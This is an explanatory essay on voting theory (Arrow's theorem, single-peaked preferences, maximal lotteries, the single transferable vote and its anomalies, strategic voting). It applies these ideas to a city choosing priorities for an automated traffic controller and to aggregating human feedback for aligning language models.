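The ballots used in the proof form a majority cycle because Arrow's theorem and Condorcet's paradox are formally related. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni proved that the theorem generalises the paradox when rankings contain no ties, and Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to rankings with ties. Changing the voting rule therefore moves the difficulty without removing it. Still, a voting system need not go wrong in every vote. As Arrow said of voting systems, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times."

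### Single-peaked preferences

The theorem assumes that voters might rank the options in any way, but their actual rankings are often more limited. Suppose five residents vote on the length of a pedestrian phase. Their ideal lengths are 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, and each likes a setting less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median ideal, 20 seconds, beats any longer setting because three residents want 20 seconds or less, and it beats any shorter one because three want 20 or more.

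Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, pairwise majorities always form a consistent order, with the median voter's ideal at the top. When the number of voters is even, ties can make the order inconsistent. Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking to the real voters.

Black's result explains the difference between the city's two electorates. The first electorate's rankings fit on a line that runs from short journeys through safety to clean air, with 40 voters at one end, 25 in the middle and 35 at the other, so the median voter wants safety. The second electorate's rankings don't fit on any line. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves it to the reader to check this for Condorcet's three-voter example. The rankings can't fit because each option is some voter's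 last choice, and no voter ranks the middle option on a line last.

The contractor can't order citizens to have single-peaked preferences. David Miller suggested that discussion might help people agree on what the choice is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. Christian List and colleagues found evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect. Preferences about one dial at one junction may be single-peaked without any discussion, but this is much less plausible for a system that trades speed, injuries, noise and exhaust against one another.

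### Accepting less than a full order

A weaker requirement is that only the city's strict preferences be consistent. A could then tie with B and B with C even though the city prefers A to C. This is still enough for the path independence that Plott wanted. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's other conditions are compatible with this requirement, but Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule satisfying them all creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can together impose any preference and can each veto any preference they oppose. A small oligarchy rules the city. If everybody belongs to the oligarchy, the city prefers one aim to another only when no citizen objects, so all three aims tie on the second set of ballots.

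The city could also ask only for a winner instead of a ranking. This only partly helps, because Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that choose only a winner or a set of acceptable options. But with some methods, the problem arises only when there are cycles. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) describes a rule that disregards the smallest majority win in each cycle. In the second electorate, short journeys beat safety by 30 votes, safety beats clean air by 48, and clean air beats short journeys by 22. Dropping the 22-vote win leaves short journeys undefeated.

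Clean air's supporters could fairly complain, because a majority of 61 to 39 prefers it to the winner. If safety left the ballot, the cycle would vanish and clean air would win. The rule violates Arrow's independence condition but satisfies a weaker one, under which a defeat in one election also holds in another if voters rank the two options the same way and the second election has no new or stronger cycles involving them. This compromise seems reasonable, because some majority has to lose in a cycle and the rule overrides the narrowest one. The losers still have to accept that a margin of 48 should count for more than a margin of 22.

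Arrow's framework also excludes information about how strongly people hold their preferences. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) stresses that his result depends heavily on this often unstated assumption, because non-dictatorial rules become available once strengths of preference can be measured and compared between people, though whether anyone can make such comparisons is a separate problem.

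### Letting a lottery decide

If the three aims are in a cycle, the fairest response may be to draw one at random, though not necessarily with equal chances. A maximal lottery is a random draw that no single option, and no other lottery, beats on average in majority votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In a cycle of three, each aim's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Those margins are 48, 22 and 30, which happen to add up to 100, so short journeys get 48 per cent, safety 22 per cent and clean air 30 per cent.

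We can see why these weights balance by matching the lottery against each fixed aim and multiplying each margin by the probability that the contest happens.

| Fixed rival | Lottery's average gain | Lottery's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short journeys | Clean air drawn: 0.30 × 22 = 6.6 | Safety drawn: 0.22 × 30 = 6.6 |
| Safety | Short journeys drawn: 0.48 × 30 = 14.4 | Clean air drawn: 0.30 × 48 = 14.4 |
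| Clean air | Safety drawn: 0.22 × 48 = 10.56 | Short journeys drawn: 0.48 × 22 = 10.56 |

When the lottery draws the rival itself, the result is a tie. Every row averages to a tie, so no fixed aim or mixture of aims has an average majority over the lottery. The same calculation solves a game of rock, paper, scissors in which some wins score more points than others. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models.

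Lotteries rightly treat a cycle as a near-tie, but they have drawbacks too. Once the city has drawn an aim, at least 61 citizens still prefer a particular alternative to it. Ranking an aim lower can also raise its chance of being drawn. For example, safety's chance goes up if five of its supporters move it to second place behind clean air. Safety then beats clean air by only 38 votes, and the new probabilities are about 42 per cent for short journeys, 24 for safety and 33 for clean air. Many people would also object to settling a question about road deaths by chance, though the city could instead rotate its priorities in these proportions over the year.

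### How often majorities cycle

All this matters less if cycles are rare, as they seem to be in elections for public office. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in large sets of ranked ballots and found none in 16 of 1,936 elections, or less than 1 per cent. Those 16 were 2 of the 538 American elections and 14 of the 1,070 Scottish council elections. All 328 Australian elections had a Condorcet winner.

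In both American cases, the cycle depended on a small margin. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters had ranked Hutchinson above Manigo instead of below her, there would have been no cycle. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, the smallest margin in the cycle was 15 votes. The city's second electorate is extreme by comparison, since its smallest margin is 22 votes in 100.

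Small groups choosing among many options are less likely to produce a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and about 26 per cent had no Condorcet winner. Some of these were probably ties, which are common when few people vote. In an earlier analysis, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes but only 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100. Results also vary with the subject. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86 per cent of the elections in its collection had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of those built from rankings of cities did.

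Elections for office may be a poor guide to how often cycles would arise in automated systems. Voters usually choose among a handful of candidates, whom parties and newspapers have already arranged from left to right. A traffic controller has thousands of possible settings that differ in several ways. If 25 voters rank the options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 8 per cent with three options and about 48 per cent with ten. Real opinions are more orderly than that, but adding options may still make cycles more likely. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* also cautions that there is too little research to know how common cycles are in elections of various sizes.

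### Is there a popular will?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew on Arrow's theorem to argue that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. The same ballots can yield different winners under different rules, and when majorities cycle, the result depends on who controls the agenda. Since outsiders can seldom tell whether the rules or the agenda decided a given result, he thought, no result can be taken as what the people want. Riker still valued elections, but only because they let voters remove officials.

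Riker supported this with historical cases. In 1846 the United States House of Representatives voted on the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in any territory acquired from Mexico. Riker reconstructed the members' preferences and concluded that their majorities had cycled. But the members never submitted rankings, so he had to infer them from a few votes and what he knew about the factions.

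Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He reexamined the well-known historical examples, including the Wilmot Proviso, and argued that in nearly all of them the evidence did not show a cycle. He also argued that real preferences are similar enough for reasonable voting rules to agree most of the time. Ballot data collected since then, which let researchers count rankings instead of guessing them, mostly support him on elections.

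That doesn't fully answer Riker. The political theorist Sean Ingham has argued that Arrow's theorem threatens the populist idea of legitimacy even if cycles never occur. Someone who claims authority for a result because of the rule that produced it has to defend that rule for the ballots people might have cast, not just the ones they did. And the city's first electorate had no cycle, yet three familiar rules produced three different priorities.

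But Riker's conclusion is too strong. Even in the second electorate, 74 of 100 citizens prefer safety to clean air, so a system that put clean air first and safety last would be ignoring something the people want. Although no single ranking can respect every majority preference in that electorate, a machine can still be wrong about the popular will.

### Does the theorem rule out an AI system aligned with everyone?

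Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people who compare a model's answers are treated as voters, any rule for combining their choices must break one of Arrow's conditions. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model with everybody through a democratic process, and that universal alignment by this method is impossible. In his numerical example, 30, 45 and 25 per cent of the voters hold three different rankings. He uses it to show two rules disagreeing, but the rankings also form a majority cycle.

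Arrow's theorem doesn't quite support the conclusion. It shows that no rule meets all five conditions, but many meet four, so developers have to choose between imperfect rules. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) had already suggested that the constraints behind the theorem may not apply to AI systems. It named the assumption that preferences can't be compared between people and the need to give voters an incentive to be honest. Comparing preferences between people would avoid the theorem's result, if someone can find a way to do it. The incentive to be honest is irrelevant, because the theorem holds even if every voter tells the truth.

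Unrestricted domain is a more promising condition to relax. If most people agree about which answers are dangerous or useless, many of the combinations of rankings that the proof relies on will never arise. But a developer can't count on such agreement about abortion or immigration, where people most want to know whose values a model follows. Adding raters would not remove the problem either. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves Arrow-like theorems for systems that see only a sample of a population's preferences on many issues. Qiu traces the impossibility to a cyclic structure in the collective rankings that a system may produce. This structure is always present in Arrow's setting because the system there may produce any ranking.

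A developer might also do without a full social ordering. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that an AI system should follow the partial ordering on which society generally agrees. The system would violate social alignment only if it contradicted that agreement. Where people truly disagree, their preferences would not determine what it should do.

The result depends on how much agreement counts as "general". With a threshold of 70 per cent, the city's second electorate agrees only that safety comes before clean air. With a threshold of 60 per cent, it agrees on all three comparisons, and the cycle returns. No voter with a consistent ranking can support more than two of the three links in a cycle, so a threshold above two thirds always prevents a cycle among three options. With ten options, the threshold has to exceed nine tenths to give the same guarantee. The more options a system has,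 the less guidance this method gives it, and the system must still act where there is no general agreement.

Standard training methods don't take this route. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually compress people's comparisons into a single score for each answer. Scores can't form a cycle, so this method produces a consistent order even when the raters collectively have none, and it has to break one of Arrow's other conditions.

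Mishra's claim of impossibility also rests on a theorem by Sen, which doesn't require a social ordering. Sen showed that no rule can handle all preferences, respect unanimity and give two people the final say over even one private matter each. Sen's original example shows the conflict better than Mishra's adaptation, in which one outcome satisfies every requirement. In Sen's example, a prude and his libertine neighbour have one copy of a racy novel between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it herself than see it go unread. If the prude may decide whether he reads it or nobody does, nobody reads it. If the neighbour may decide whether she reads it or nobody does, she reads it. But both would rather the prude read it than the neighbour,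 so each of the three outcomes violates somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

The conflict arises because each of them cares about what the other reads. A system that ignored these external preferences would avoid the conflict. A language model can also give different users different answers, so its developer need not settle every private matter collectively. Sen's theorem is therefore most serious for a model that gives everyone the same answer and also takes into account what each user wants other people to be told.

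Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of for everybody. This helps if the members of each group agree more than the whole population does, but even three pupils sharing a classroom chatbot can produce a majority cycle. He also recommends that developers publish their voting rule along with the model, which OpenAI, for one, was not doing when he wrote. That advice doesn't depend on any claim of impossibility, because if several defensible rules give different answers, the people who live with the result need to know which one the developer chose.

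## How does the single transferable vote work, and what does it guarantee?

The city could give its traffic system a short list of principles instead of a single overriding aim. A minority that would lose any contest for first place might then still get one of its principles onto the list. The single transferable vote (STV) uses ranked ballots to fill several places, and divides those places among groups of voters roughly in proportion to their size. In *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, Aziz and Lee (2017) describe STV as the standard way of doing this for about 120 years when voters rank individual candidates rather than parties. Ireland elects the lower house of its parliament by STV, Australia its Senate and Scotland its local councils.

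### The count

Versions of STV differ in detail. The Scottish one, which McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) set out in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, works like this:

1. Each voter ranks as many of the options as she likes.
2. Officials work out the Droop quota, the number of votes that secures a place. They divide the number of votes by one more than the number of places, round down and add one.
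3. An option that reaches the quota wins a place and keeps a quota's worth of votes. Its surplus passes to the next choices on its ballots. Every ballot moves on, but only at a fraction of its value, which is the surplus divided by the votes the option held.
4. If no option reaches the quota, officials eliminate the one with the fewest votes and pass its ballots to their next choices.
5. Officials repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have filled every place, or until only as many options remain as there are places. Those options then win even without a quota.

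Suppose 100 citizens choose three principles from a list of six. P1, P2 and P3 would speed up traffic, while Q, R and T would protect people who live beside the roads. On the ballots, 51 citizens rank P1, P2, P3; 30 rank Q, R, T; and 19 rank R, Q, T. The quota is 100 ÷ 4 + 1, or 26, the smallest whole number that four options cannot all reach with 100 votes.

| Principle | First choices | After P1's surplus moves | After Q's surplus moves | Result |
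|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 26 | 26 | Wins |
| P2 | 0 | 25 | 25 | Wins |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 26 | Wins |
| R | 19 | 19 | 23 | Loses |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses |

P1 has 25 votes more than the 26 it needs, so each of its 51 ballots transfers to P2 at a value of 25/51, or about half a vote. Q has four more than it needs, so each of its 30 ballots transfers to R at 4/30 of a vote. One place remains, and none of the others has reached 26. P3 and T are eliminated with no votes, then R is eliminated with 23, and P2 takes the last place with 25.

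If each citizen had voted for three principles, P1, P2 and P3 would all have won by 51 votes to 49. Under STV, the 51 voters use about half their voting power on P1 and the rest on P2, so they have none left for P3.

The size of the quota can change the result. The main alternative, the Hare quota, divides the votes by the number of places, which gives 33⅓ here. Only 17⅔ of P1's votes would then transfer, P2 would be eliminated before R, and the last two places would go to Q and R. The majority of 51 would therefore have one principle on the list, while the minority of 49 would have two. Aziz and Lee give this as a reason to prefer the Droop quota, under which a slight majority of voters gets a slight majority of places. *The Australian Vote* (2025) adds that when seats go to party lists, the Droop quota tends to give large parties slightly more than their share. But because the quota is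 smaller, a minor party also has a better chance of reaching it once.

### Proportionality for solid coalitions

STV guarantees proportionality for solid coalitions, a property the philosopher Michael Dummett popularised in 1984. A set of voters N′ is a solid coalition for a set of options C′ if every voter in N′ ranks every option in C′ above every option outside it. The voters need not agree on the order within C′. The property requires that, for any whole number ℓ, if N′ contains at least ℓ quotas of voters, then at least min(ℓ, |C′|) of the options in C′ must win. The minimum is needed because a coalition with ℓ quotas may support fewer than ℓ options.

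The 49 citizens who want to protect residents disagree about whether Q or R should come first, but all of them rank Q, R and T above everything else. They therefore form a solid coalition, which is entitled to one place because 49 is more than one quota and less than two. Whether the other 51 are entitled to a second place depends on rounding. With a quota of 26, they would need 52 voters, so they are guaranteed only one place. Aziz and Lee avoid this by setting the quota just above the unrounded figure of 25, which entitles 51 voters to two places.

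Dummett's reason for the condition was that a minority shouldn't have to coordinate its votes. If citizens could each vote for only one principle, the 49 would need to agree beforehand on how many of them should back Q and how many R. With STV, they can rank the principles as they please, and the transfers combine their votes.

Aziz and Lee prove that STV meets the condition for whichever quota it uses, provided that it transfers surpluses as fractions of votes. In one common version, officials set aside whole ballots for each winner, and the guarantee fails. Suppose ten voters fill seven places. Six of them rank A, B, C and D in that order, while each of the other four puts a different favourite first. The quota is at most 10/7, or about 1.43, so the six voters make up at least four quotas, and A, B, C and D should all win. But if each winner uses up two whole ballots, the six have no ballots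 left after A, B and C win. D is then eliminated, and the other four voters' favourites take the remaining places. The two versions differ by one line of the algorithm, so the contractor could remove the minority's protection without anyone noticing.

The condition also protects only voters whose top choices coincide. Douglas Woodall, a mathematician who compared STV's properties in the journal *Voting Matters* in 1994, gives an example that can be applied to the city. Suppose 100 citizens choose two principles. Short journeys are the first choice of 36, safety of 34 and clean air of 30, and everyone's second choice is giving ambulances priority. The quota is 34, so short journeys and safety must win. But head to head, the ambulance principle would beat short journeys by 64 votes to 36, safety by 66 to 34 and clean air by 70 to 30. It is the Condorcet winner, but it must lose because two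 groups are each large enough to claim a place for a principle they prefer.

Woodall concludes that the Condorcet principle is undesirable when there are several places to fill. That seems right for a parliament, where a group wants its own spokesman, but less so for a list of instructions to a machine, where an omitted principle has no effect. A city that used STV would do well to adopt by a separate vote the principles nearly everyone accepts, and use STV only for the disputed places.

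### Later choices and near-identical options

Officials look at the second choice on a ballot only after the first choice has won or lost. A voter therefore can't harm her favourite by adding a second choice, a property that Woodall named later-no-harm. She can't help her favourite by adding one either. The Borda count lacks later-no-harm, because the points a voter gives her second choice may help it beat her first. STV's supporters value later-no-harm highly, since voters can rank more candidates without worrying about hurting their favourite, but Dummett thought the property "quite unreasonable".

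The city's first electorate illustrates his complaint. There, 40 citizens ranked short journeys first and safety second. Short journeys survived to the final round of the instant runoff, so officials never counted those citizens' second choices. They eliminated safety, although it would have beaten either rival head-to-head. A Condorcet method would have counted the 40 citizens' preference for safety over clean air from the start. The runoff protects a voter's first choice by not counting lower choices unless the first is eliminated, so it sometimes misses agreement that appears only in the lower choices.

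The single-winner rule, instant-runoff voting, also prevents near-identical options from losing to another option because they split the vote. The economist Nicolaus Tideman called options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (Delemazure and Peters, 2024) treats independence of clones as one of the rule's defining features. In the city's second electorate, 39 citizens put short journeys first, 35 safety and 26 clean air. Suppose "quick trips by car" is added to the ballot, and the 39 divide 20 to 19 between the two wordings. Under plurality, safety now wins. Under instant-runoff voting, the wording with 19 votes is eliminated first, its votes transfer to the other wording, and the count continues as before.

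This protection weakens when there are several places. Suppose 70 citizens want safety, 30 want clean air, and the city has room for two principles, so both win. If the 70 replace "safety" with "safe crossings" and "safe junctions", and each wording gets 35 first choices, proportionality requires both to win and clean air loses its place. Woodall points out that any rule meeting the Droop version of Dummett's condition must allow this. He also gives a two-seat election in which splitting one winner into clones moves the other seat from one unrelated candidate to another. Whoever words the principles can therefore affect which ones win, even if every citizen ranks them honestly.

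### When extra support loses the vote

In the second electorate, instant-runoff voting elects short journeys (J). Clean air (C) is eliminated first, and its 26 ballots pass to J. Now suppose ten of the 35 supporters of safety (S), who all rank C second and J last, move J to the top of their ballots.

| Ballots | J | S | C | First out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 39 | 35 | 26 | C | J beats S, 65 to 35 |
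| Ten safety supporters move J to the top | 49 | 25 | 26 | S | C beats J, 51 to 49 |
| The same ten stay at home | 39 | 25 | 26 | S | C beats J, 51 to 39 |

When ten people who had put safety first switch to short journeys, short journeys go from winning to losing. The switch eliminates safety, which short journeys could beat, and sends clean air to the final round instead. Theorists call a rule monotonic if moving a winner up some ballots can never make it lose, so the single transferable vote is not monotonic.

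The last row may be worse. The ten citizens rank short journeys last, but their honest votes help short journeys win. If they had stayed at home, their second choice would have won.

STV shares these faults with instant-runoff voting, and Woodall showed that removing them requires a trade-off. He proved that no rule can combine two basic majority requirements, the guarantees that later choices neither help nor harm earlier ones, and a strong form of monotonicity, the requirement that extra first-choice support never hurt a candidate. A rule that meets the majority requirements and this strong form of monotonicity must therefore give up at least one of the two guarantees about later choices.

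### Burlington and Alaska

Two American elections show both faults in real ballots. In 2009 Burlington, Vermont, re-elected Mayor Bob Kiss, a Progressive, over the Republican Kurt Wright and the Democrat Andy Montroll. In August 2022 Alaskans elected the Democrat Mary Peltola to a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives over the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. The Burlington figures come from *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) and the Alaskan ones from Graham-Squire and McCune's *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022).

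| | Burlington, 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes with three candidates left | Wright 3,297; Kiss 2,982; Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799; Palin 58,973; Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,314; Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266; Palin 86,026 |
| Third-placed candidate against the winner | Montroll 4,067; Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859; Peltola 79,451 |
| Third-placed candidate against the runner-up | Montroll 4,597; Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217; Palin 63,618 |

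In both elections, the candidate eliminated in third place was the Condorcet winner. Wright would have won in Burlington under plurality, as Todd and Volić note, so three defensible rules would have given the city three different mayors.

Both winners, Kiss and Peltola, would have lost if some voters had ranked them higher. If 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, who would then have beaten Kiss. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola by about 2,400 votes. Alaska also had a no-show problem. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Begich would have won, which they would have preferred to Peltola's victory.

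Burlington's voters repealed the system soon afterwards. It is harder to say whether either result was unjust. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) states that a majority of voters preferred Begich to Peltola, but the 87,859 who did were only about 47 per cent of those who voted, because many ballots ranked neither candidate. Peltola's final total was about 48 per cent. Graham-Squire and McCune think both candidates had a strong claim, and that if Begich had won, Peltola's supporters would have protested that she had far more first choices.

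Defenders of instant-runoff voting also appeal to Arrow's theorem, since every method based on rankings has weaknesses. But non-monotonicity is an avoidable weakness, as plurality and the Borda count are both monotonic. Defenders therefore have to show that the advantages of instant-runoff voting outweigh it.

### How common the failures are

For *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023), the same two researchers later collected every American ranked-choice election they could find from those years in which nobody won a majority of first choices. They report that the Condorcet winner lost in only two of these 182 elections, Burlington and Alaska. In three elections the winner could have lost by gaining support, and in one some voters could have got a result they preferred by staying at home. These rates would be lower if the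 sample included elections that somebody won in the first round. When Alaskans voted again in November 2022, with the same three main candidates, none of the failures recurred and Peltola was the Condorcet winner.

Scotland provides the best evidence on multi-seat STV. McCune and Graham-Squire searched the ballots from 1,079 council elections held between 2012 and 2022, all but 30 of which filled more than one seat. They found at least one anomaly in 62 of the elections.

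| Anomaly | What happens | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Committee size | A candidate who would win with fewer seats loses when there are more | 9 of 1,049 (0.9%) |
| Upward | A winner would lose after moving up some ballots | 23 of 1,079 (2.1%) |
| Downward | A loser would win after moving down some ballots | 17 of 1,079 (1.6%) |
| No-show | A loser would replace a winner if some voters who prefer the loser stayed at home | 39 of 1,079 (3.6%) |

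By turning out to vote in the Shetland Islands in 2017, one voter helped her last choice defeat her second. The quota was 299, and a candidate named Campbell had exactly 299 first choices. Without one ballot that ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake last, Campbell would have won a round later. That would have changed how other winners' surplus votes were transferred, and Valente would have beaten Westlake to a seat.

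Such cases occur only in elections with several seats, where a slightly larger or smaller surplus may be enough to cause an anomaly. With one seat, an anomaly can arise only if the order of elimination changes. This difference helps explain why no-show anomalies were the most common type in Scotland and the least common in the American sample.

The Scottish rates are probably a little low, because no known method is sure to find every anomaly of the last three types. Anomalies are also much more common in close elections. In 43 of the Scottish contests, the count reached a stage where three candidates, including at least one eventual winner and one eventual loser, were within 5 per cent of the leader among them. Thirteen of those 43 contests had an anomaly. But the number of people affected is small. Each no-show anomaly requires a small and carefully chosen set of ballots, so a rate of 3.6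 per cent doesn't mean that 3.6 per cent of voters should have stayed at home. McCune and Graham-Squire doubt that anyone could exploit these anomalies.

Scots elect their councils every five years, but an automated system might hold votes far more often. If it held one every week and those votes resembled Scottish council elections, about three a year would contain some kind of anomaly.

Incomplete ballots are a more frequent problem. In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner finished with less than half of the votes cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist and dropped out of the count. Some cities cause this by limiting how many candidates a voter may rank. Where the limit prevented a full ranking, 57 of 72 winners fell short of a majority, compared with 38 of 110 elsewhere. One San Francisco supervisor won in 2010 with 24 per cent of the votes cast.

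Requiring voters to rank every candidate can also lead to many invalid ballots. Delemazure and Peters recall the Australian Senate election of 1983, when voters in New South Wales had to rank 62 candidates for ten seats and 11 per cent of ballots were invalid. After a reform let people rank fewer candidates or choose a party's list, the figure fell to 3.5 per cent. Delemazure and Peters suggest allowing ties, so that a ballot counts fully for each of its highest-ranked options still in the race. With this change, the single-winner rule remains independent of clones and STV remains proportional. Allowing ties would suit a vote on principles, since few citizens could sensibly rank 62 of them but many could sort them into three or four groups.

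### Is the guarantee worth the faults?

John Stuart Mill placed STV "among the greatest improvements yet made in the theory and practice of government". Woodall calls the Droop version of Dummett's condition indispensable to a fair election, and would accept a different rule only if it also met that condition. Dummett disliked STV and proposed a rival based on the Borda count, but he granted that no system could do more to guarantee minorities representation. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) calls a related solid-coalitions property desirable but not crucial, even for electing parliaments.

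Proportionality doesn't require STV's erratic response to extra support, which is the strongest reason to consider other rules. Aziz and Lee propose a rule that begins by counting first choices. Any option with a quota wins, and its supporters together lose one quota of voting power. When no remaining option has a quota, the count also includes everyone's second choices, then third choices, and so on. On the city's 100 ballots, the winners are P1, P2 and Q, the same as under STV. The rule meets a stronger version of Dummett's condition, and when there is only one place to fill, extra support never makes a winner lose.

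This gives up later-no-harm, because second choices start to count while first choices are still in the running, so a voter who lists a second choice may help it defeat her favourite. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the voters. People who follow politics through parties may rank several options without much worry, but citizens faced with unfamiliar principles might reasonably stop after one. McCune and Graham-Squire say that we can't decide mathematically whether STV's benefits outweigh its anomalies. The low Scottish rates are compatible with either answer, but they are evidence against the claim, sometimes made by STV's defenders, that the anomalies hardly ever happen.

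### What a machine could do with the winners

The evidence above comes from elections of people, so any conclusion about a machine's principles is an inference. The main difficulty is that STV selects a set of winners without ranking them, while an automated traffic controller that has to choose between two aims needs a ranking.

The order in which the principles won their places can't serve as that ranking. Q won its place before P2 did, but 51 of the 100 citizens prefer P2 to Q. The same 51 also prefer P3 to Q, so a ranking by majority comparisons would put all three traffic principles at the top. STV includes Q because it doesn't let those 51 people decide every place.

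The city also can't build a ranking by running the count for one place, then two, then three. McCune and Graham-Squire construct an election with 501 voters in which B wins if there is one seat, but A and D win if there are two. On real ballots cast in Moray, in the north of Scotland, in 2017, the candidate who would have won a single seat would not have been among the winners of three. A principle could therefore be the city's choice for top priority without being among its top three.

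STV is better suited to electing people. Suppose the citizens elect a board to supervise the traffic system. Its members can argue, learn how a setting affects a particular street, and trade support on one junction for support on another. A member elected by a minority may still lose most of the board's votes, and a share of the seats doesn't ensure a share of the decisions over time. But she can at least speak for her voters when an unforeseen case arises.

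Principles can't bargain with each other when they conflict. If P1 requires the system to keep the main roads moving and Q requires it to hold traffic away from homes, they conflict every time a main road backs up into a residential street. If the controller settled these conflicts by counting principles, two of the three would favor traffic, and Q might never change a light. The city could instead give Q priority on certain streets or at night, or set a limit on exhaust that P1 and P2 may not exceed. Any of these would give the 49 citizens behind Q some influence over the system, but none of them follows from the ballots, so the city would have to choose among them separately.

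## Can voters, or those who run the vote, bend the result?

So far the citizens have ranked the three aims honestly. But a voter who can guess how others will vote may get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Suppose the city holds a third vote on its top priority, using instant-runoff voting.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Short journeys (J) | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) |
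| 31 | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) | Short journeys (J) |
| 30 | Clean air (C) | Short journeys (J) | Safety (S) |

The count eliminates clean air, whose 30 ballots pass to short journeys, and short journeys beat safety by 69 to 31. Suppose one of safety's 31 supporters moves clean air to the top of her ballot. Safety falls to 30 first choices and clean air rises to 31, so the count eliminates safety instead. Safety's 30 ballots pass to clean air, which beats short journeys by 61 to 39. The voter ranks short journeys last, so she gets a result she prefers by lying about her first choice.

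### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting a preference. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the rule is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation.

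The theorem is about rankings, but Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a wider result about game forms, his term for any procedure in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. People might grade the options, divide points among them, or simply drive while a machine records their behavior. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, no game form can guarantee everyone an action that is best for them whatever the others do, so replacing rankings with scores doesn't remove the problem.

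In the third vote, one person's best ballot can depend on how others vote. If two supporters of short journeys expect the lie, they can put safety first, which keeps safety in the count and lets short journeys win after all. If another safety supporter expects that, she can switch to clean air too, and clean air wins again.

The theorem is easiest to prove with two voters, Ann and Ben, and three aims that can each win. The proof assumes that neither voter can ever gain by lying. Each ballot that Ann might cast leaves Ben a menu of the aims he could elect by varying his own ballot. His honest ballot must elect his favourite aim on that menu, because otherwise he could gain by lying.

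1. *If both put the same aim first, it wins.* Some pair of ballots elects that aim. Let Ann and then Ben replace those ballots with honest ones that put it first. It must keep winning, since otherwise the person who had just switched would gain by switching back. Ann's first choice is therefore always on Ben's menu.
2. *Ben's menu depends only on Ann's first choice.* Suppose two of her possible ballots put J first, but only one of them leaves C on the menu. If Ben ranks C first and J second, that ballot elects C and the other elects J. If the ballot that elects C is Ann's honest one, she gains by casting the other.
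3. *The menu holds either Ann's first choice alone or all three aims.* Suppose she puts J first and the menu holds J and S but not C. If she ranks J, C, S and Ben ranks C, S, J, the result is S, her last choice. By putting C first she could have made C win, so she gains by lying.
4. *The menu can't hold one aim for some of Ann's first choices and three for others.* Suppose it holds only J when she puts J first, but everything when she puts S first. If she ranks S, J, C and Ben puts C first, C wins. She would have done better to put J first.

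Ann is a dictator if the menu always contains only her first choice, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains all three aims. The proof extends to more voters by adding them one at a time.

Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives several reasons to worry about manipulation, though some theorists think democrats needn't. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and afterwards nobody can tell how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain power over the rest, and everyone wastes effort guessing what others will do. The loss of information may matter most to the city, because its engineers want to learn from the ballots what people value, as well as which aim won.

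### Can a rule make useful lies hard to find?

If a voting rule can't prevent voters from gaining by lying, it might still make a successful lie too difficult to compute. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested this in 1989, after finding that many familiar rules offer no such protection. Under plurality or the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can put the option she wants to elect at the top of hers, then fill each lower place in turn with any option that still lets the top one win. If no remaining option can fill the next place, no ballot she could cast would elect the option she wants.

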